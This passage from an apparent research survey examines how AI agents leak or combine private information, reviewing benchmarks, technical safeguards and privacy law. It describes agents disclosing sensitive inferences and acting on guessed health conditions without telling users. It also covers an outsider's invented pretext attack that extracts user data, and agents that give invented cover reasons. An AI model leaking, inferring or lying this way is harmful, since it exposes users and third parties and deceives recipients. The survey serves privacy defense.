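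Fu and colleagues also tested GPT-5 under pressure from users, and its violation rate nearly doubled when the user listed material to include. In their example, a manager wants an employee to get feedback on his code and tells the agent to mention that she has considered delaying his promotion. An agent that does so has followed an instruction rather than misjudged what to share. Whether it should have refused is the same question as whether Maya's agent should mention Tom's father's stroke.

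The choice of scenarios also raises the reported leak rates. AgentCIBench draws its scenarios from an automated search for cases in which trial agents completed the task and leaked. AgentCIScope includes only tasks that had already made an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol leak. As a hypothetical example, if 5% of everyday tasks carry a risk of leaks and an agent leaks in 60% of those, its everyday leak rate is 3%, but a benchmark made up only of risky tasks would report 60%. Goel and Gurevych therefore advise using their figures to rank agents, not to estimate how often people's agents leak. Nobody has yet published a good estimate of the everyday rate.

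### The theory's name and its substance

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue in *Position* that researchers who test language models often invoke contextual integrity without applying it. They checked nine works against Nissenbaum's four theses. Seven used all five parameters, but only one treated privacy as appropriate flow. The others used a narrower definition, such as keeping sensitive data secret, sharing as little as possible or complying with a statute. None of the nine worked with actual norms or evaluated whether the norms were legitimate.

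PrivacyLens met only the criterion on the five parameters. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that it takes its norms from regulations and crowdworkers' answers, neither of which is the same as a norm. Photographing a stranger on a train, for instance, may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. They see some value in such studies, but want researchers to say plainly when they are testing compliance or data minimization.

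The newer tests reflect the first thesis somewhat better. CI-Work, AgentCIBench and AgentCIScope forbid an item only for particular recipients, so an agent may be allowed to send a fact to one person but not to another. AgentSCOPE is closer to data minimization, because it counts any sensitive data the task doesn't need as a violation.

AgentSCOPE covers the five parameters best, because it records all of them for every flow. The others are weak on the transmission principle. CI-Work replaces it with the sender's task, which is a purpose rather than a condition such as confidentiality. For each item, AgentCIScope lists the subject, the information type and the barred recipients, but not the terms on which someone first shared it, so a confidence like the sister's "don't tell Mum yet" would be hard to represent. Dong and colleagues include the purpose in their rules, which is close to Datta's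 proposal to add use as a sixth parameter.

All five newer tests still rely on substitutes for norms. AgentCIScope's are the most elaborate, but a model playing a relaxed person is weaker evidence of norms than even a survey of relaxed people would be. None of the scores depends on an evaluation under the fourth thesis.

Such an evaluation can be short. In one AgentCIScope task, a recruiting coordinator's agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, tells a hiring manager that an applicant has disclosed a misdemeanor from 2017. The norm of withholding this record lets compliance staff assess it before it can prejudice the manager. This serves fair hiring, so the norm deserves respect. However, the case is less clear because the user asked for "any candidate-specific context that affects where someone stands".

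The criticism matters more for the guest's preferences than for flagrant cases. An agent following a rule of data minimization would withhold those preferences, though sharing them might fit a hotel's customs. But on any theory of privacy, an agent shouldn't tell Emma's manager about her fertility treatment unless she wants it to.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also complain that none of the works they reviewed checked whether rewording a prompt changed the results. AgentCIScope has more than four wordings per scenario on average, but these are meant to tempt agents into leaking, so they don't show how much a neutral rewording matters.

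### Single secrets and combined conclusions

These tests measure one consequence of aggregation well. An agent that can read several applications often takes an item from one context and discloses it in another. The tests hardly measure compositional inference, because almost every forbidden item appears in full in a single source. CI-Work instructed GPT-5.2 to make each item a single, "atomic" piece of information, and AgentCIScope's software confirms that every protected value appears somewhere in the applications. Emma's calendar and her mail each reveal her treatment on their own. TOP-Bench, by contrast, requires that no single tool's output support the conclusion.

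An agent could therefore pass a test for forbidden items and still reveal a secret. Suppose Emma's assistant tells Michael which mornings she will miss over the next two weeks. Michael needs to know this, so the message contains no forbidden item. But a colleague who has been through IVF might recognize the pattern of early visits to a clinic. A judge with a fixed list of forbidden items may also fail to notice when an agent states a conclusion that appears in no source.

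The scores offer some indirect evidence about the risk of combining information. On AgentCIScope, agents guarded credit cards, Social Security numbers and passwords better than preferences, booking details and other ordinary-looking information, and the calendar leaked more than any other source. Calendar entries and bookings are typical of the details that together can reveal something sensitive. An agent that withholds only recognizable secrets will share such details freely.

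Agents that leak also tend to reveal several items at once. When Grok-3 broke a norm in CI-Work, it revealed about two of the four forbidden items on average (4 × 26.7% ÷ 50.9%). The models that Dong and colleagues tested copied an average of 3.25 of the four forbidden details in sessions where they leaked any. A recipient who gets several items can combine them, even if the agent has inferred nothing.

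An agent may also act on information that its messages don't reveal, like the agent that left the posting abroad out of its list. In a small test for this, Dong and colleagues gave two DeepSeek models profiles that differed only in income, barred the use of income, and checked whether the product tier the models chose varied with it. In 60 runs, they found no sign that it did. To check that the method could detect such an effect, they also did runs in which the rules allowed the tier to depend on income.

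That design could also test for compositional inference, though none of these studies used it that way. A researcher could run the job search for the woman with the Tuesday appointments many times, with the charity's letter in her inbox in half the runs and only her calendar in the rest. If the agent left out the posting abroad more often when the letter was there, it would have combined the two sources, even if it never mentioned her health.

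## Technical ways to limit combination

In most tests of agents, the model can read everything and has to decide what to leave out. Engineers can take over part of that decision by restricting what the model reads, checking what it sends or training it differently. The expense report example is a good test for each method. In that example, a restaurant charge, a calendar entry, a recruiter's contact card and a search about non-compete clauses led an agent to tell a manager that an employee might be leaving.

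### Norms written as logic

A computer can enforce a norm only if someone states it exactly. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum, 2006) states norms in temporal logic, which can express the order of events with terms such as "at some earlier time". The paper uses this logic to write out parts of three American laws, on health, children's and financial data.

The model consists of parties who send one another messages. A set of triples records what each party knows at a given moment. For example, (manager, employee, salary) means that the manager knows the employee's salary. When a message arrives, the recipient gains a triple for each fact in it.

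Parties can also infer new attributes from ones they already know. A computation rule (T, t) means that anyone who knows all the attributes in the set T about a person can compute the attribute t about that person. For instance, someone who knows a postal address also knows the postal code. A rule for the expense report might be ({lunch guest, non-compete search}, job hunting). Such rules are all or nothing, so they can't express that two clues make a conclusion 29% likely.

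Norms then restrict the messages. Take the US rule that patients may see their psychotherapy notes only with a psychiatrist's approval. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

inrole(p₁, clinic) ∧ inrole(p₂, patient) ∧ q = p₂ ∧ t ∈ psychotherapy-notes → Once ∃p (inrole(p, psychiatrist) ∧ send(p, p₁, approval))

The formula means that a clinic p₁ may send a patient p₂ information about that patient from psychotherapy notes only if a psychiatrist has already sent the clinic an approval. It covers all five parameters: the sender (p₁), the recipient (p₂), the subject (q), the information type (t) and the transmission principle (the part after the arrow).

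Barth and colleagues treat a message as containing everything that follows from its contents. If one message to the manager mentions both the lunch guest and the search, it also contains "job hunting", and any norm about job hunting applies. But suppose the agent sends the two facts in separate messages. Neither message contains the conclusion, and the manager reaches it by computing, which is not sending, so a norm about sending "job hunting" never applies. To catch the combination, a rule has to mention the earlier message as well:

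send(p₁, p₂, m) ∧ contains(m, q, lunch-guest) → ¬ Once ∃m′ (send(p₁, p₂, m′) ∧ contains(m′, q, non-compete-search))

This rule forbids the agent from revealing the lunch guest's identity to anyone it has already told about the search. A second rule would have to cover the opposite order, and others would have to cover facts that the manager hears from someone else. The logic can express all of these rules, but it requires a list of dangerous combinations, as Patil and colleagues' defenses did, and an inbox of 1,000 messages contains 499,500 pairs of messages.

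### Reading one file closes another

The same idea can restrict what an agent reads. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes such a rule for financial firms. To keep a consultant who advises one oil company from seeing a competitor's confidential files, the firm sorts its clients into conflict-of-interest classes, such as oil companies and banks. A consultant may start with any client, but after opening a file on Oil Company A can no longer open one on Oil Company B. The consultant can still open a bank's files because banks belong to another class.

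To prevent a consultant from reading both Oil Company A's and Oil Company B's files, the system has to keep a record of what each consultant has read. Checking each request alone isn't enough, because opening B's file is fine for a consultant who hasn't seen A's.

Brewer and Nash's policy also restricts writing. Suppose one consultant can read the files of Oil Company A and a bank, and another can read those of Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first consultant copies A's figures into the bank's file, the second can read them there. To prevent this, the policy bars a consultant who can read two clients' confidential files from writing to either. Personal agents need a similar rule if they share a memory or, as Shane Mac's agents did, connections.

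For the expense report, an engineer could put contacts and search history in the same conflict class, so that the agent couldn't open the searches after looking up the lunch guest. With the invented likelihood ratios used earlier, this lowers the probability of job hunting from 55% to 20% (odds of 12 to 49). Also blocking access to the contacts once the agent has read the calendar would stop the inference, but then the agent couldn't tell whether the lunch was business or private.

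Brewer and Nash's conflict classes were easy to define because everyone knows that two oil companies compete, but nobody would think to put the woman's calendar and a charity's fundraising letter in the same class.

### Reading only what the task needs

A milder rule limits the agent to the data its task requires. Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues (2024) built an early version, AirGapAgent, with two models. The first receives the user's data and the task, and selects what the task needs before any contact with an outsider. The second receives only that selection and talks to the outsider.

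AirGapAgent is designed to resist an outsider who invents a situation in which disclosure seems appropriate. One such message cut the share of user data protected by an ordinary Gemini Ultra agent from 94% to 45%. AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attack, because one model selects the data the task needs and a second model, which talks to the outsider, receives only that data.

For the expense report, the first model would probably leave out the search history, which again lowers the probability to 20%. It would keep the charge, the calendar entry and the contact card because the agent uses them to classify the lunch.

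Selection can't do better than this when the needed items are the same ones that together reveal the conclusion, as in TOP-Bench, because it keeps all of them.

Engineers can reduce the information that the main agent receives. Filing an expense report requires knowing whether a lunch was for business, but not who came. A small separate program could look up the guest and return only "business" or "private", so the main agent never sees the card identifying the guest as a recruiter. That program would still have access to the combined clues, but it would output one word instead of free text. However, someone has to decide what the program should answer for each kind of task, and people want personal agents largely for tasks that nobody planned for.

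### A gate outside the model

AirGapAgent still relies on a model to choose the data. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an ordinary program as a gate between an assistant and an organization's documents. People label each document in advance with its sensitivity and the roles that may receive it. The gate compares the label with the requester's role and, for sensitive documents, also checks a list of the people whose records the requester may see. For example, a nurse can open charts only for her own patients. The gate never reads the wording of a request, so clever wording can't make it release more documents.

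The researchers tested the gate on an invented clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, which gives 2,520 possible requests. The gate allowed the 259 requests it should have and refused the rest, which mainly confirms that they programmed it correctly.

In another test, six language models labeled the documents instead of humans, with one model tested both with and without extended reasoning. The models matched the human label for sensitivity on 78% to 86% of documents, but matched the list of permitted roles on only 23% to 80%. With the models' labels, the gate wrongly allowed 9 to 64 requests and wrongly refused 26 to 100. When a model labeled the same documents five times, 13 to 124 of the gate's decisions changed from one run to another.

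Documents often don't specify who may receive them, just as the saved note about the sister's pregnancy left out her request for secrecy. One person wrote all the reference labels, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements with that person's judgment, but this doesn't explain why each model's own answers were inconsistent.

Privacy Conductor wouldn't block the expense-report inference, because the assistant has the same permissions as the person asking, and employees may read their own calendars, contacts and searches. The gate also doesn't take earlier requests into account, so it can't respond to a combination of requests. It controls what information reaches the assistant, but not what the assistant then writes to the manager.

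### Apple's controls on the Mac

On October 2, 2026, Apple announced tighter controls on Full Disk Access, a macOS permission that gives an app the user's files, mail, messages and browsing history. The permission exists so that backup apps can work. Apple warned that the risks of such access "will grow substantially" as AI agents become more capable and autonomous (Tsai, 2026, *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*). It also acknowledged that access to communication apps can compromise the privacy of the people a user writes to, even if they never installed the app that has this access (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*).

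In a November test version of macOS 27.3, the default button for giving an app Full Disk Access now lets the user choose particular folders instead, according to Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*. To grant everything, the user has to confirm each type of data separately and enter a password. Another setting covers apps that control other apps, and Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, gives the example of allowing Mail but not Messages. In a later test version, the prompts also show how many emails or messages an app could read, according to Levytam (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access to Specific Private Folders*.

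Permissions that users granted earlier remain in effect. Apps can't tell the system which folders they need, so they have to send users to the settings with instructions. Heer (2026), in *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS*, worries that ordinary utilities will trigger the same alarming warnings, and that people may then take the warnings less seriously. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, generally likes the changes but partly sympathizes with the complaint that Apple's own Siri AI has comparable access without the same prompts.

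If an employee blocked an agent from reading the browsing history, the non-compete search would no longer appear in the expense report, but the other clues would. The controls also apply only to data on the Mac, so they don't affect a cloud agent that reads a bank account or an online calendar through its own connection. An employee also can't tell much from the number of emails an app could read about what those emails would reveal when combined with the calendar.

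### Checks before disclosure

A check on outgoing messages can take the recipient into account. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, which works within a single prompt. The model lists the planned flows by their five parameters, decides whether to allow each one, and then writes the message. Developers can add rules, such as keeping phone numbers private. On PrivacyLens, PrivacyChecker lowered the leak rate from 33% to 8% for GPT-4o and from 36% to 7% for DeepSeek-R1.

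Microsoft also converted PrivacyLens into live tests, in which agents used real tools such as Gmail and Notion. These are the leak rates for OpenAI's o3:

| Test | Privacy instruction only | With PrivacyChecker |
|---|---|---|
| Two tools, static | 17.4% | 7.3% |
| Two tools, live | 24.3% | 6.7% |
| Three tools, static | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Three tools, live | 28.6% | 16.7% |

The check removed 58% to 72% of leaks with two tools but only 27% to 42% with three. Microsoft concludes that the method scales to settings with many tools, but these figures suggest otherwise. The workflows may have differed in other ways too, but a safeguard that becomes less effective as sources are added is poorly suited to preventing leaks that result from combining them.

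PrivacyChecker would probably keep the non-compete search out of the expense report. The date, the restaurant and the guest's name are normal in an expense report, so PrivacyChecker might well allow each of them. No source states the conclusion, and PrivacyChecker can reject it only if the model lists it as a flow.

*PrivacyFlow* addresses this gap. Before the agent acts, a planning stage goes through five steps:

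1. It rates how sensitive the requested data are, and looks for information that would move from one context to another.
2. It breaks the task into steps, and records for each piece of data who created it, for what purpose and whom it concerns. It also notes what each recipient already knows.
3. It simulates what each recipient could infer by combining the new information with that background knowledge.
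4. It checks every flow, including any inferences from the simulation, against the norms.
5. It approves the plan, blocks it, revises it or asks the user.

The third step matters most for combinations. In a pilot test, a meeting agenda included the phrases "SIV procedure deviations" and "remediation actions". Neither phrase mentioned a confidential audit, but together they revealed it to the manager under review.

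The researchers tested PrivacyFlow on 986 series of about six tasks each. Across six models, it reduced the number of tasks with a leak by 53% to 80%. The table gives the results for three of these models:

| Model | Series without a leak, before and after | Average usefulness, before and after | Tasks in which it asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% → 75.1% | 0.97 → 0.94 | 3.1% |
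| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% → 68.8% | 0.96 → 0.91 | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% → 75.3% | 0.92 → 0.77 | 89.4% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash still leaked information in a quarter of the series, although 95% of single tasks had no leaks. This is roughly the rate expected if leaks occur independently across six tasks, since 0.95⁶ is about 74%. GPT-5.4 avoided leaks partly by asking the user about nearly everything. The user in these tests was another model, which accepted most proposals, whereas a real person would soon tire of the questions.

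PrivacyFlow is the only one of these safeguards designed to catch the expense-report inference. Its simulation could predict that a manager who reads a recruiter's name on a claim will draw conclusions, and PrivacyFlow could then remove the name. But it isn't reliable. In one failure, the agent used the vague phrase "medical hardship" in a message to a hospital's debt collectors, who could look up the clinical records. The overall scores cover all of PrivacyFlow's steps, so they don't show how much the simulation contributes.

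The planner also has to draw a dangerous conclusion in order to detect it. The manager may never learn that the employee is job hunting, but the planner's notes, stored on the provider's computers, might now contain that conclusion explicitly. If the agent is a channel to the provider, the safeguard prevents a violation involving the manager but creates a new one by revealing the job search to the provider. The provider could reduce the harm by deleting the planning notes after each task.

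### Training a model to withhold

Developers can train the model itself instead of adding a check, as TOP-Align did with examples of conclusions drawn from combined information. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model first reasons about which details the task needs. Its score rises when it completes the task with appropriate information and falls when it discloses anything else. The training set had only about 700 synthetic examples.

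Microsoft reports results on PrivacyLens, with helpfulness scored up to 3. In each cell, the leak rate comes first and helpfulness second.

| Model | Before | Told to reason about norms | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% / 1.78 | 28.8% / 1.17 | 31.1% / 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% / 1.99 | 44.8% / 2.13 | 33.7% / 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% / 1.05 | 21.3% / 1.29 | 18.5% / 1.18 |
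| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% / 2.37 | 42.8% / 2.27 | 33.9% / 2.30 |

Training reduced leaks by about a third in three of the models and had almost no effect on Llama, which already leaked little but was also the least helpful. Helpfulness barely changed for Qwen2.5 14B and rose slightly for the others, so the training didn't simply teach the models to say less. These models are small, so it's hard to tell from the results how much a stronger one would improve.

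The reward used to train Lan and colleagues' model concerns which details to include, and PrivacyLens scores one secret at a time. The model might learn to omit a search history from an expense report, but these results don't show that it would recognize when a lunch, a charge and a name, each acceptable to share separately, together reveal a job search.

### Vaguer wording and cover stories

All these safeguards depend on a withheld fact staying hidden, but recipients ask questions, and an obvious gap can itself be a clue. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to protect a private fact in a reply: leaving it out, describing it more vaguely, and replacing it with an invented but plausible reason. Seven models wrote replies for 792 scenarios. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then played the recipient and asked two natural follow-up questions. It then tried to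 guess the private fact from the whole conversation.

An exact guess counted as a full leak, and a guess of the right category counted as half a leak. The combined score is usefulness multiplied by the share not leaked.

| Reply | Leak score | Usefulness | Combined score | Rise in exact guesses after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.694 | 6.2 points |
| Leaves the fact out | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.730 | 8.3 points |
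| Vaguer wording | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.664 | 11.8 points |
| Invented reason | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.764 | 3.9 points |

Vaguer wording did worse on the combined score than no protection, partly because of how the scoring works. "I have a medical appointment" reveals a category, so it can count as half a leak even where workplace norms accept it, as they would for Lena's scan. The follow-up result is stronger evidence because it counts only exact guesses. Vague answers sounded evasive and prompted questions, and the models then revealed more.

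The invented reason scored best because it was more useful, though it leaked more than silence and is usually a lie. Xiao and colleagues call it "disclosure management" and compare it to telling a manager about "a personal appointment" instead of a therapy session. But that statement is true, so by their own definitions it belongs with the vaguer wording. They limit invented reasons to facts about the user and exclude cases where the recipient needs the truth. Yet in one of their examples, the agent tells the user's partner that a different, made-up colleague caused a confidentiality breach at work.

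Inventing a different lunch guest on an expense report would falsify a financial record. Leaving the guest out might work if the form doesn't require a name. "Lunch with an outside contact" is honest, but it would tend to make a manager ask who the contact was.

### Noise and a privacy budget

Differential privacy adds random noise to an analysis so that changing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. When analyses with ε₁, ε₂, …, εₖ are combined, their total ε is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ, so a data holder with a fixed privacy budget stops answering when the sum reaches it.

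A total differential privacy budget limits what the whole set of answers can reveal, which a cap on each item can't do. With a total budget of 1, the answers could multiply an observer's estimate of the odds that an employee is job hunting by at most 2.7, which would raise a 2% probability to about 5%.

Differential privacy suits statistics because random errors mostly cancel out in an average over many people. They don't cancel out when an agent needs a single fact from one person's mailbox. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* describes a local version, in which people add noise to their own data before sending them. If a calendar used this version with ε = 1 to answer whether Thursday morning is free, the answer would be wrong 27% of the time. An expense report with random amounts would be worse than no report. A provider could still use differential privacy to study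 how its customers use their agents.

### What separation costs

People connect several accounts because the combination is useful. If a designer splits an agent's six applications into two groups of three, a single agent can use only six of the 15 possible pairs, so nine kinds of two-application task stop working. In AgentCIScope, a typical task used 2.3 applications. Separating travel and family calendars would also prevent an agent from fulfilling the request for a flight home in time for a daughter's recital.

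Under Brewer and Nash's Chinese Wall policy, a firm with five competing oil companies as clients needs at least five consultants to cover them all. Extra agents cost less than extra consultants, but someone still has to combine the agents' results. If the user does it, the agents save less work. If another agent does it, that agent can make the inference the wall was meant to prevent, unless the others pass on very little.

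When language models labeled the clinic's documents, the gate wrongly blocked 10% to 39% of legitimate requests. PrivacyFlow took 3.9 times as long with Gemini 3.8 Flash and processed 2.9 times as much text. It caused 240 new failures to complete a task properly and fixed 73 old ones.

Some of that loss wasn't necessary to protect privacy. In 201 of the 240 new failures, neither the ordinary agent nor PrivacyFlow had leaked anything, and most of those 201 came from incomplete actions, such as a message without a detail the recipient needed. Better planning could recover much of this loss, but not the errands that a wall blocks, because an agent has to see both sides to do them.

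## Laws that regulate the combining of data

Engineers can choose whether to keep an agent's data sources separate. A few laws limit that choice by setting conditions on when organizations may combine data, even data they obtained lawfully.

### Welfare rolls and payrolls

In 1977 the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare matched the federal payroll against welfare records to find improper payments. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022) describes this exercise, Project Match, as one of the first well-known cases of a federal agency matching data. The Privacy Act of 1974 already limited what data agencies could share with one another, but it had an exception for any "routine use" compatible with the agency's purpose in collecting the data. The White House budget office interpreted that exception broadly, and by 1988 a House committee knew of no match that the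 Privacy Act had prevented.

In 1988 Congress passed the *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, which regulates the "computerized comparison" of sets of records to check who is entitled to benefits, recover debts or examine federal payrolls. Before a match, the agencies must sign a publicly available agreement that states the purpose, the legal authority, every data element they will compare and an estimate of any savings. The agreement lasts at most 18 months and can be renewed for up to a year.

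An agency also can't cut someone's benefits just because two lists match. An official must first independently check the result and, where relevant, whether the person could use the money in question. The agency must then tell the person what it found and normally wait at least 30 days before acting. Under a similar rule, the agent that guessed its user was ill would have had to check the guess and tell her before it left the posting abroad off her list.

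The Act covers only government bodies, so it doesn't apply to that agent. According to Ortiz, the Senate's original bill also covered companies and other private organizations, but the House removed them. The Act exempts comparisons done by hand and many matches for tax and law enforcement. Congress has amended it ten times, most recently in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Data Integration and Individual Rights*.

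Even within its scope, the Act at first barely affected the quality of agencies' decisions about matching, according to *Computer Matching* (1993), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Act also states that it doesn't authorize a national data bank linking different agencies' records on individuals. An agent connected to someone's mail, bank and calendar creates a similar data bank, though a small, private one that the user sets up willingly.

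### When many sightings become a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to conduct a search. For a long time, following a car on public roads didn't count as a search, because anybody could see the car. But in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that police had conducted a search when they tracked the car of Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner, by GPS for 28 days without a valid warrant.

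The court reasoned that a stranger might see any one of Jones's trips but would not see a month of them. The month of trips also revealed things that no single trip did. The court observed that a visit to a gynecologist reveals little about a woman unless, for example, she goes to a baby supply store a few weeks later. This reasoning, known as the mosaic theory, resembles Nissenbaum's reply about the ten shoppers who each glance at a cart.

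In later cases, the Supreme Court found a search in shorter and shorter periods of tracking:

| Case | Tracking | Why it was a search |
|---|---|---|
| *Maynard* (2010) | 28 days of GPS | The whole revealed more than the separate trips |
| *Jones* (2012), the same case on appeal | 28 days of GPS | Police had physically attached a device to the car |
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Seven days of phone company records | The records gave a detailed history of a person's movements |
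| *Chatrie* (2026) | About two hours of Google location data | Even short tracking can reveal private associations |

In *Jones*, the majority relied on the physical intrusion, but five of the nine justices accepted in separate opinions that long-term GPS tracking could by itself violate reasonable expectations of privacy. *Carpenter* made a similar view binding, and *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026) notes that the ruling covered as little as seven days of location records. The ruling was also important because it protected records held by a phone company, although courts had usually ruled that people lose protection for information they give to a business.

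The law professor Orin Kerr made the best-known objection in a 2012 article, *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*. Courts had traditionally examined police actions one at a time. To judge a series of actions, they have to decide how long it must be, whether GPS data and camera footage belong to the same series, whether two police forces' efforts add up, and whether a month's break starts the count again. Police can't easily obey a rule if nobody can tell them when it begins to apply. The same difficulty arises with an inbox. In the invented job-hunting example, the third clue pushed the probability past 50%, but nothing about that clue showed beforehand that it would.

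Justice Samuel Alito wrote in *Jones* that courts needn't find the exact point at which tracking becomes a search, because four weeks was clearly too long. He added that police who are unsure can always get a warrant. In 2012, Christopher Slobogin proposed that legislatures set time limits, requiring a court order for tracking that lasts more than 20 minutes and a warrant, which needs stronger evidence, after 48 hours. Such limits are arbitrary, but the law already accepts other arbitrary limits, such as speed limits. In 2013, David Gray and Danielle Citron suggested that courts instead ask whether the technology makes broad and indiscriminate surveillance possible. This test suits agents best, because a designer knows in advance what an agent can read but not how many clues it will find.

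*Chatrie* avoided the problem in another way. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police used a geofence warrant, which demands location data for the phones near a place at a certain time. A federal appeals court ruled that accessing such data was not a search, at least when the access was limited (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Accessing Google Location History Records Is Not a Search*). *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) supported the government. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held that even a short look at such data is a search, and left the appeals court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026).

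If the first look at a person's records is already a search, courts don't have to decide how many looks add up to one. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* therefore suggests that the ruling may end the mosaic theory in practice. But this reasoning applies only to records that courts protect individually. If police pooled single sightings of a car from many street cameras, courts would still face Kerr's question.

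The ruling probably also protects much of what an agent reads. The Court compared location history to emails, documents and calendars, which "a user reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers (quoted in WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, 2026). Police may therefore need a warrant to get an agent's notes about its user. But the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it doesn't limit what a provider infers or what an agent tells a manager.

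### Purpose limitation and inferred facts in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, avoids Kerr's question because it applies from the first piece of personal data. It also covers companies as well as governments. Under its principle of purpose limitation, an organization may collect data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later process them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Unless the subject consents or a law provides for the new use, the organization has to consider:

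- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the subject;
- the nature of the data, such as whether they concern health;
- the possible consequences for the subject;
- safeguards such as encryption.

The second factor brings the test close to contextual integrity. But American officials interpreted the same word, "compatible", broadly enough to allow nearly every match. One difference is that independent regulators and courts enforce the GDPR, whereas the budget office that interpreted the American exception was part of the government that wanted the matches.

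The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data, meaning data that reveal someone's health, sexual orientation, religion and certain other matters. An organization needs a listed exception to process them, such as the subject's explicit consent. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, for publication online. In Case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that publishing the name counts as processing sensitive data, because readers can deduce a person's sexual orientation from it.

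In 2024 the court applied similar reasoning to guesses, holding that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data even though the customer may be buying them for somebody else. So a provider that stored "probably having cancer treatment" would have a weak defence if it argued that the woman with the Tuesday appointments might be the clinic's accountant. It is less clear whether her calendar entry was already health data before the agent read the charity's letter.

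Case C-252/21 (2023) concerned Meta's linking of people's Facebook accounts to data from its other services and from their visits to other companies' websites and apps. Germany's competition authority had ordered Meta to stop doing this without users' consent. The court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the stricter rules for sensitive data. An inbox is a good example of such a mixed set. The court added that users must be free to refuse particular kinds of processing without giving up the whole service, though the company may, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent alternative.

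Under Article 5(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, the largest platform companies, called gatekeepers, may not combine personal data from a core service, such as a social network, with data from their other services or from third parties unless the user freely consents. If the user refuses, they may not ask again for the same purpose within a year. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for breaching this article by making users either pay or let it combine their data for personalized advertising.

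If Meta offered Muse in Europe, it would therefore need specific consent before combining a user's Facebook data with her inbox. A single "Allow" for everything would probably not be enough. A smaller company could offer the same agent without these limits, since Article 5(2) applies only to companies that the Commission has designated. The rule also requires only the user's consent, so it does little to protect the people who wrote to her.

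The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. This section describes the rules as they stood before any such amendments. DWF's *Newsletter Tech / Data* (2026) lists a joint opinion by the EU's data protection authorities on an Omnibus proposal. CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a July note from France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, still applied the established principles of purpose limitation and data minimization to agents.

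### Who is responsible for a personal agent

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the party that determines the purposes and means of processing. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* treats identifying the controller as the starting point for any analysis. When Lena asks her agent to move a meeting because of her hospital scan, she sets the purpose, but the provider has largely decided how the agent searches and how long it stores information. If the provider also uses her mail to improve its models or choose advertisements, it acts for its own purposes and is the controller for that use.

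Lena herself may have no duties under the GDPR, which exempts a person's "purely personal or household activity". That would cover organizing a mother's birthday lunch, but not an expense report, which is part of a business. The Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly, and in 2014 refused to apply it to a home security camera that also filmed the street.

The provider can't rely on its user's household exemption, because the GDPR's preamble states that the law still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household activity. It would be odd to call the provider only a processor, since the user is exempt and no controller would then have duties. That is a good reason to treat the provider as a controller, at least for the choices it makes itself.

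If the agent and its model run entirely on the user's computer, no provider processes the data. Fewer companies then see the messages of the user's correspondents, but the correspondents have no one to hold responsible under the GDPR as long as the user stays within the household exemption.

When a provider is a controller, it needs a legal basis for processing correspondents' data. The provider could claim a legitimate interest in helping its user when it processes the message from the colleague who was thinking of quitting, but it would have to weigh that interest against hers. The colleague could ask what data the provider held about her and, in some circumstances, have it erased. She can use these rights only if she knows about the agent. The GDPR generally requires controllers to inform people whose data they get from someone else, but makes an exception if this would take disproportionate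 effort, as contacting everyone whose messages are in a million inboxes might.

The case of the brother whose sister told him in confidence that she was pregnant is harder. Pregnancy is health data, so a legitimate interest isn't enough, and the sister never gave his provider her explicit consent. A strict reading of this rule would stop an agent from reading almost any ordinary inbox. Webmail companies face a similar difficulty, so a court might look for a narrower reading. But the Court of Justice's rulings on inference and mixed data make one harder to justify.

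### Regulators' guidance on agents

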